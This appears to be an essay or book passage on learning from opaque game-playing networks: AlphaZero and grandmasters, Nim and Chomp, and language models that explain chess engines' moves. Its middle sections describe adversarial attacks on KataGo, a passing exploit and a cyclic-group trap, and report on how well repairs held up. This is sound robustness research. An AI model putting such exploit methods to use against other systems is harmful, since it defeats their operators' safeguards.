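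Willingham (2023) reported in *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* that Go players have also changed how they think about their moves since AlphaGo's victories. Better moves alone wouldn't show that players understand the programs' reasons. A professional can memorise a program's opening move and the best replies to it, and play that opening well without knowing why the program prefers it. This lack of understanding shows when an opponent leaves the memorised lines. A test of understanding therefore needs unfamiliar positions, like those in the grandmaster study, rather than a comparison of opening moves.

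In November 2026, the science journalist Grace Huckins asked in *MIT Technology Review* whether people could learn from networks in this way outside games. The article, "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", is an excerpt from Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the article describes the grandmaster study as a success but notes that it is hard to judge how completely the players understood AlphaZero's ideas. Been Kim, who co-wrote the study, told Huckins she wants her children to be able to become experts in something and keep the satisfaction of deep understanding.

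Huckins doubts that the method will transfer easily to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Grandmasters can win with moves they can't explain, but scientists would probably not be satisfied with methods they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, perhaps soon, and calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science". Krenn thinks other tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could help break such solutions into parts people can follow.

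## Weaknesses nobody could read off the network

Go players have used KataGo's advice since 2019 without understanding it, which seemed safe because the program was far stronger than any of them. In late 2022, researchers discovered a kind of position that KataGo misjudges so badly that a good amateur can beat it. Although KataGo's network is public, nobody had found the weakness by inspecting the network or in years of ordinary play.

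### A ring of stones

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups surround each other and neither is safe, the players race to fill each other's liberties. The group with more liberties usually wins, so judging the race many moves ahead requires counting liberties accurately.

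A cyclic group is one that closes into a ring around enemy stones. In the games KataGo loses, the opponent places some stones where KataGo will surround them, and KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring. The opponent then gradually encloses the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and often this estimate drops sharply only one move before the opponent captures the whole ring.

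### Training an opponent to find it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They trained it almost the same way as KataGo, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's policy to choose the opponent's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the weights.

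The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an untrained network would lose every game to a strong version and learn little. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules KataGo was trained on, an empty area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are doomed. The adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won. It won 99.9% of games this way, and its training took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

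Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new one against the repaired program, and it discovered the attack on cyclic groups:

| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

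These figures are for KataGo without the passing rule. With the rule, the adversary won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo is already stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, but they leave little doubt that more search doesn't solve the problem. Search could find Leela's overruled mates because the value showed the win one move later. Here the value is wrong until shortly before the capture, so most lines in the search tree end in positions that the network also misjudges.

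Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, so it is not simply a better player than KataGo.

The attack is also simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones, though a human professional would practically never lose with that handicap. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles, these players learned a method that can be stated in one sentence: they get the program to build a large ring, then surround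 it.

### Why KataGo gets rings wrong

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a LessWrong discussion, *Go has been un-solved*. The network Wang and colleagues attacked is convolutional, so each layer passes information mainly between neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the stones in both directions, with each stone adding its own liberties.

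In an invented example, a group consists of four stretches in a row, A, B, C and D, with 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties. B receives a count of 1 from A's side and 3 from C's side, which add up to the correct total of 4. If D bends round and connects to A, the count from each side includes the liberties of all three other stretches, which makes 4. B then gets a total of 8, and further trips round the ring would add the same liberties again. A group that is about to lose a race can therefore appear to have plenty of liberties.

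Small rings cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can span the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. A counting method that fails only on these adds almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to replace it.

In many of the misjudged positions, the error disappeared when Wu edited the position to break the ring, even when the stones inside were still surrounded. Wu also tested three other Go programs, including Leela Zero (a separate program from Leela Chess Zero), and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. These tests make it very likely that the ring matters, but they don't show that the network adds up liberties in the way Wu described, and Wu was only a little over 70% confident of the general explanation.

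Studying the activations has added little so far. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (sets of activations, with one number for each point of the board) differed strongly. Retraining KataGo on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where the network processes something about the ring, but without a causal intervention it doesn't establish that these channels cause the error or explain how the miscount happens. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network wrote in the LessWrong discussion that one group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting and had made little progress.

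### Repairs that didn't hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. Within about two months, Wu reported dramatic changes in the network's policy and value on many such positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained network at only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against retrained networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

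In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. For one repair, they alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary, over nine rounds. For the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play until, using a long search, it played at roughly the level of top human players.

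| Program | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained against the nine-round version with less than 5% of that version's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Each retrained program also defended well against attacks it had already encountered, but remained vulnerable to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, which people find about equally easy to handle.

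The transformer result is evidence against the convolutional network being the main cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots. Wu's account could still be right for KataGo, because the transformer might have learned a different faulty method of counting, and a much deeper transformer might do better. But an explanation based only on how convolutional layers pass information can't explain the weakness in both networks.

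In a later discussion of this work, *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer put more emphasis on how varied these positions are. The ring may be large or small, the stones inside may be alive or dead, and either side may also be racing against other groups. Self-play includes enough different ordinary races for the network to learn from, but little of that learning seems to carry over to rings, and an adversary needs to find only one combination that the network still gets wrong.

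Tseng and colleagues also found the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, in a line of play that depends on taking one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it worked less well against longer searches. KataGo's input includes both the rule in force and the moves it forbids, but the network's predictions didn't change when the developer switched between versions of the rule in these positions. The rule almost never matters in real games, where the same shape is usually harmless, so the network had probably learned to ignore the rule.

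In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the 65% attack to its training. The May version still lost 56% of its games to a new attack. KataGo has since gained support for transformer networks, but after the experiment with a transformer, there is little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness.

### Nim, where the rule is known

Nobody knows a complete rule for choosing the best move in Go, so people discovered the cyclic weakness only because an opponent won with it. In some simpler games the best moves are known exactly, so researchers can check a network on any position. The classic example is Nim. Two players take turns choosing one of several piles and removing one or more counters from it, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

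The winning rule uses the exclusive-or of the pile sizes. Write each size in binary and look at each column: the result has a 1 where the number of 1s is odd and a 0 where it is even. For piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 010 in binary, or 2. The player to move wins by making it 0, which is possible only by reducing the pile of 3 to 1. The piles are then 1, 4 and 5, with an even number of 1s in every column. Any move by the opponent changes a single pile, so it leaves at least one column with an odd number of 1s, and the first player can always make every column even again. An empty table also has an exclusive-or of 0, so the first player eventually takes the last counter.

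This rule is a fully explicit strategy. It takes a few lines to state, anyone can check it, and its proof covers every position. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested whether an AlphaZero-style program could learn to play by it. A revised version of the paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*.

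They trained a small network on games that start with five piles (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), six (adding 11) and seven (adding 13). The value correctly predicted the winner in about 90% of positions with five piles, a little over 60% with six and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. The policy for seven piles was also hardly better than chance at finding winning moves. The seven-pile game has only 645,120 possible positions, far fewer than the number of games AlphaZero played to learn chess.

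Even in the five-pile game, the network had serious weaknesses. In the starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which takes the whole pile of 9. But with piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last pile, which loses. The only winning move takes seven. After 65,536 simulations, the winning move had received one visit (0.0015%), and after more than four million it had received about nine. The low prior can't be the whole explanation, because the search soon evaluated taking eight as losing, and a high value on the winning move's first visit would have led the search to visit it again. The network's value for the resulting position must also have been wrong. The same combination of a low prior and a wrong value makes KataGo's search ineffective against cyclic attacks.

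### Winning without knowing the rule

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly from every position. In one of their examples, a game starts with one pile of two counters and 100 piles of one. The first player wins by taking the pile of two. After that, every move removes exactly one pile, so the first player always takes the last counter. A program that has memorised that first move would win every such game, but it might be unable to determine who is winning in other positions from the same game, where the answer depends on whether the number of single counters is odd.

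Whether a count is odd or even is unusually hard for a network to learn. Training improves a network gradually by strengthening patterns that help a little. In chess, half the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. But in a row of places that each hold one counter or none, seeing all but one place gives no idea whether the total is odd. A pattern that covers only part of the position therefore doesn't help at all, so training has nothing to strengthen. Wrong labels make this worse, because in early self-play a player often wins from a lost position.

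Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments that help narrow down the cause. In the first, they replaced the network with a table that stores separate numbers for each position. In five-pile Nim, the table's policy was about 80% accurate, roughly twice as accurate as the network's, so self-play and search had produced usable training targets. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain piles. The network learned this game within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in this game is to take one counter at a time, so the result mainly shows that the program worked and is only weak evidence that odd and even were the obstacle.

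The study's scale also limits what it can prove. The program ran at most 100 simulations per move in training, and Zhou and Riis say they didn't set out to prove Nim impossible for such programs. The input matters too. Queen Mary University of London's online demonstration, *NIM*, describes a network that does better when it also sees the previous position. It can then learn to undo the effect of the opponent's last move without working out the exclusive-or of the whole board.

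Large chess networks share some of this difficulty. Zhou and Riis set up a pawn endgame that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value estimates were right about both moves, and the search found the win after examining a few positions.

### Chomp and Connect Four

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) looked for the same gap in Chomp and Connect Four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular bar, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top left square loses. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. A computer can calculate the best moves in both games, so Kong and colleagues could check every move their program made.

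On square Chomp boards, the program played perfectly in the games examined. These boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Rectangular boards have no such symmetry, and the program made a losing first move on them in all 60 test games, although the first player can always win.

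Kong and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the policy for agreeing with a perfect solver, and left the search and the value targets unchanged:

| Game | Best moves, self-play only | Best moves, with solver | Faultless games, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |

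Without the solver's help, no game in any row was faultless. The improvement in Chomp suggests that the network could represent much better play than self-play had taught it. But the network didn't learn an exact rule. On the 10 × 11 board, where all 60 games were faultless, the program chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. In Zhou and Riis's terms, it had become a champion but not an expert. Showing the network several recent positions helps in Nim, but it didn't help in Chomp, where one move can change a large part of the board.

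The Connect Four figures probably make the program look worse than it is. The solver scores a quick win above a slow one, so a move that still wins may count as a mistake. AlphaZero's training treats all wins alike, so it does not directly favor the quicker one. But some of the errors were real, because the program repeatedly failed to win from winning positions. In self-play, players went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost. Each of those games would train the value estimate to rate a lost position as good.

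### Was opacity to blame?

Whether the lack of readable reasons caused KataGo's weakness is a separate question from whether it kept people from noticing the weakness. Saying that KataGo had a hidden weakness because nobody can read its weights confuses the two.

The evidence for the first claim is poor. Large rings are rare in self-play, and adding a few games that contained them quickly improved KataGo's judgement. The lookup table for Nim doesn't state the rule either, yet its policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. The absence of stated reasons can't explain this difference, because the table and the network share it. The form of the network, the choice of training positions and the errors in the self-play results are more plausible explanations.

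Readable programs have undetected faults too. Stockfish 12 had an odd endgame bonus for badly placed knights. Anyone could look up the code, but they had to think of checking that part to find the fault.

Still, the same mistake would probably have been easier to catch in written code. A programmer who counts liberties by following connected stones has to mark the ones already visited, or the program will keep returning to the same stones. Anyone who forgot this would notice in the first game, because even a square block of four stones contains a loop. KataGo had learned to handle the common loops and failed only on large ones, which hardly ever appear in ordinary testing.

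Readability would have helped more with the repair. In the written routine, marking visited stones corrects the count for rings of every size. The researchers could fix the passing trick in a similar way, by stating which moves to forbid, and this stopped that attack completely. For cyclic groups they could only supply examples, and the network generalised poorly from them. A correct liberty count wouldn't settle every race between groups, but it would remove the error that Wu suspects.

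The researchers found all of these weaknesses without reading the networks' weights. The adversary needed only the network's outputs. Wu identified the importance of the ring by editing positions, and KataGo's developer traced the gift attack to a neglected rule by changing that rule and watching the predictions. So far, external tests have worked much better than inspecting activations for finding weaknesses and describing when they occur.

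Such tests take a lot of computing power and can't rule out remaining weaknesses. In the nine-round arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender, and the final defender still lost to new attacks. By contrast, a short proof shows that the rule for winning Nim has no exceptions. A readable version of KataGo would not necessarily come with such a proof. KataGo's developer says races between groups are so varied that even professionals who have studied them all their lives find many difficult.

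## Putting the network's judgement into words

Researchers can train a language model to read a network's activations and comment on them, instead of studying the activations themselves. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen did this with a Leela network in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). Their system, Queen, names a move and explains it in English.

Such sentences may or may not make Leela's strategy explicit, depending on whether we require them to be correct, helpful or faithful. For example, Leela advanced a pawn to b4, which trapped a white rook on b3. The comment "this traps the rook" is correct if the rook has no way out, helpful if it makes readers play better, and faithful only if the network rated the advance highly because it trapped the rook. A comment can be correct and helpful without being faithful, and most evaluations of chess commentary don't measure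 faithfulness.

### How Queen learned to explain moves

Queen joins two finished networks: BT5, a Leela network with 15 layers, and SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model with three billion weights. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted 16 new attention blocks into the language model. As the model writes each word, every block draws information from the 64 squares in one of Leela's layers, with earlier blocks using earlier layers.

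The researchers first trained these blocks on questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check or what would attack a square after a given sequence of moves. The model answered at least 96% of new questions of each type correctly. But the right answers depend only on the position, so the model could find them by recovering the locations of the pieces from Leela's activations, without learning anything about why Leela prefers a move.

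The first explanations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, which analysed 15,000 positions. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the 8,602 analyses whose recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake, and trained the combined model to imitate them. GPT-5.6 Sol received each position as text and had no access to Leela, so its reasons can't have been based on Leela's activations.

The model then went through seven rounds of self-improvement. In each round, it proposed three moves and analysed the position after each one. Another language model merged the three analyses into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing new. The researchers kept the merged analysis only if Stockfish rated its line of play above the model's earlier one, and trained the model on the analyses they kept. The loop resembles AlphaZero's, but here the training examples can include the reply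 that refutes a move, which AlphaZero's visit counts leave out.

### What the ratings measure

Queen plays less well than Leela's network does on its own, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of expressing the network's knowledge in language. They estimated playing strength from 32 games against chess programs, on the scale of the website Lichess:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
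| Median grandmaster in fast games | 2,730 |
| Queen | 2,697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| Queen's model before the seven rounds | 1,782 |
| The same early model with a text list of pieces instead of Leela | 514 |

Removing Leela therefore lowers the score from 1,782, not 2,697, to 514. The 514 is itself doubtful as a measurement, since the paper gives the same figure to a model that lost all its games. An early version that kept Leela but skipped the questions about the board also scored 514. The language model evidently needs Leela's activations to choose good moves, and needs training to read them. Neither result shows that it chooses a move for the reasons it writes.

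The researchers also checked the lines of play that Queen predicts. About two thirds contained no mistake, slightly more than for the best general-purpose language model they tested. They used no human judges for the prose, which was scored from 1 to 5 by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had written the original explanations. Queen received 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for its use of chess ideas, where a 3 means generally correct with serious errors. One published analysis gives a sensible queen move but describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

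GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own explanations 3.61 for chess ideas. It may favour its own style, but the score shows that a model can earn a better rating than Queen without access to Leela. Even a perfect score would not show that Queen's explanations describe Leela's activations.

### Reasons that come after the move

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to check that Queen doesn't just copy Leela's top move and then justify it. They took 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. So Queen doesn't simply copy, but it could still pick its own move and justify it afterwards. Queen is also a separate player that uses Leela's activations, so when it chooses a different move, its reasons can't explain Leela's choice.

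In the published examples, Queen describes the position, names the best move and then compares it with the alternatives. A language model writes one word after another, so the written comparison can't have produced the move named before it. It might describe a comparison that took place in the model's activations, but nobody has shown that it does.

A second version of Queen learned its first explanations from a program instead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The program searched for good moves with Stockfish's neural network, then described them using terms such as mobility and king safety from Stockfish's old hand-written formula. These reasons came from a formula that had no part in choosing the moves, much like the table of terms that Stockfish 12 printed. After three rounds of self-improvement, this version was rated 2,497, against 2,346 for the original at the same stage. The model evidently didn't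 need to learn from the reasons that had produced the moves in order to play well.

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model Stockfish's best line for each puzzle and told it to write an explanation as if it were discovering the solution. They call these explanations "faithful", but the language model saw only the line and some hints, such as "fork", and not how Stockfish found it. A smaller model trained on the explanations solved 48.1% of test puzzles, compared with 40.8% for the model that wrote them. Writing out such reasoning may well help the smaller model find its moves. The text would then be part of that model's decision, but it still wouldn't explain how Stockfish chose the line.

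Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested how much ordinary language models' explanations reveal about the moves they justify. GPT-4.1-mini explained its moves in endgame puzzles, and Llama-3.3-70B guessed each move from the board and the explanation. Llama was right 68% of the time with the full text, 7.3% when Parfenova masked direct references to moves, and 4.7% with no explanation. Most of the useful information was therefore the move itself. Llama is a weak chess player, though, and a stronger player might have learned more from the masked text.

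### Commentary from decoded concepts

Other systems give the language model more specific information about the network. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, trained linear probes on a Leela network for concepts from Stockfish 8, such as passed pawns and king safety. For each move, they measured how much every concept's score changed when the move was played. They then gave GPT-4o the concepts that had changed most and asked for a comment. Five experienced players judged the comments on 50 moves:

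| Source of the comment | Correctness (0 to 1) | Illegal moves or missing pieces | Long-term advantage misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 46% | 28% |
| With an engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 28% | 26% |
| With evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 20% | 28% |
| Users of a chess forum | 0.62 | not given | not given |

The concepts made the comments about as correct as comments written by people, mainly by reducing simple errors. The concepts did not reduce misunderstandings of long-term advantage, which matter most in the quiet positions that search trees explain poorly.

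The method also selects consequences of a move rather than causes of the network's preference for it. A capture might change the king-safety score a great deal even though the network preferred it because it won a pawn. To test whether king safety influenced the preference, Kim and colleagues would have had to change the activations for king safety and see whether the probability of the capture changed.

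Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to an intervention in *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*. They built two versions of a system called LLAMIA. In both, a language model can query a Leela network about a position and receive its preferred moves and evaluations as text. One version also receives activations from Leela's second-to-last layer. The version with activations scored 0.75 on an automatic measure of commentary quality, against 0.40 for the text-only version. Twelve skilled players preferred the comments from the version with activations in 72% of 180 judgements.

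When the researchers shuffled the inputs made from Leela's activations, most of the advantage disappeared, so the benefit came from what the activations contained rather than from having more input. But shuffling disrupts everything at once, so it can't link a particular reason in a comment to a particular part of Leela's computation.

### An experiment that could settle it

A language model that describes activations may also draw on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found this problem in systems that put language models' activations into words. One such system answered 64% of a set of factual questions correctly, and the same language model scored just as well when it saw only the original text and no activations. In further tests, where the describing model knew facts that the model being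 described didn't, it often reported its own knowledge.

A chess commentator therefore needs a test that changes Leela's computation but not the board. LLAMIA would be a good candidate because it reads BT4, the network that Lin and colleagues traced. In their main example, BT4 ranked a pawn capture above an immediate checkmate, but switched to the mate when they removed one feature for White's pawn on g2.

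A researcher could ask LLAMIA to explain BT4's preference twice, first using the normal activations and then using activations from a run without the pawn feature. The researcher would have to withhold the text summary of BT4's preferred moves, because it would reveal the change. The explanation "The pawn captures a knight with check" is true of the board in both runs, but it omits what determined BT4's preference. A faithful explanation would mention the pawn on g2 in the normal run. In the second run, it would recommend the mate and no longer give the pawn as a reason to avoid it.

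The experiment would also need controls, because a language model might mention anything unusual in the activations. Removing a feature that has no effect on the move should leave the stated reasons for the move unchanged. If LLAMIA passed such tests across many positions and features, that would be strong evidence that its words reflect BT4's computation. None of these studies ran such a test.

A researcher could test whether Queen's written analysis affects its choice of move by interrupting it before it names one, replacing a sentence of the analysis and letting it continue. Text can influence a language model's choice. Parfenova found that a plausible explanation taken from a different puzzle often pushed the correct move out of another model's top three.

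### Does a teacher need to be faithful?

A chess coach can teach a pupil something useful by explaining Leela's move with a reason that is true of the position, even if Leela's network picked the move on a different basis. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) similarly judge an explanation by whether its idea carries over to new positions, and explicitly not by whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. Their method has a language model write chess ideas as small programs, such as a check for who is ahead in material. The method then selects the ideas that best separate positions reached after a good move from those reached after a weaker one.

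With this method, the score for Anthropic's model Fable 5 rose from 3.1% to 29.6%. The score is strict because it counts only each idea's result on the hardest of three groups of unseen positions. Fifteen titled players preferred the method's explanations in 60% of their choices, although the margin of error includes an even split. Anyone can read, check and change these small programs, but Stockfish doesn't use them to choose its moves.

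Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, directly measured how much written advice helped players. Thirty students solved puzzles with no advice, with solutions from a chess book, or with descriptions that a language model had written from Stockfish's analysis. Their average score, an estimated chance of winning from the final position, was 0.44 without advice, 0.53 with the book and 0.51 with the language model. Perfect play would have scored 0.72. One of the generated descriptions recommended the right capture but called the captured knight a pawn. The students could read the advice as they played, so the study shows that they could follow it but doesn't show that they learned anything for later games.

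The argument that commentary can teach people without being faithful to the network's reasoning is weaker for ideas that people don't yet have. A commentator that learned from familiar explanations will tend to give familiar reasons, even if the network found something new. Bhaskar and colleagues concede that their method can't teach Queen to describe motifs it has never seen.

This approach is weakest when the network is wrong. Suppose KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning while its ring of stones is about to be captured. A good teacher would say that the ring is in danger. That comment is true, but someone trying to repair KataGo needs to know why the network evaluates the ring as safe.

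When training Queen, the researchers used Stockfish to filter out bad moves and replaced the model's numerical evaluations with Stockfish's, so Queen learned to be right even where Leela is wrong. This makes Queen better for teaching chess but less useful for understanding Leela's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues argue that concepts decoded from a network can help find the causes of its failures. For example, if a probe indicates a safe king when the king is about to be mated, the mismatch may point to the fault. But they also designed their prompts to stop GPT-4o from using wrongly chosen concepts. This makes the comments more accurate, though it could remove the mismatch needed to find the fault.
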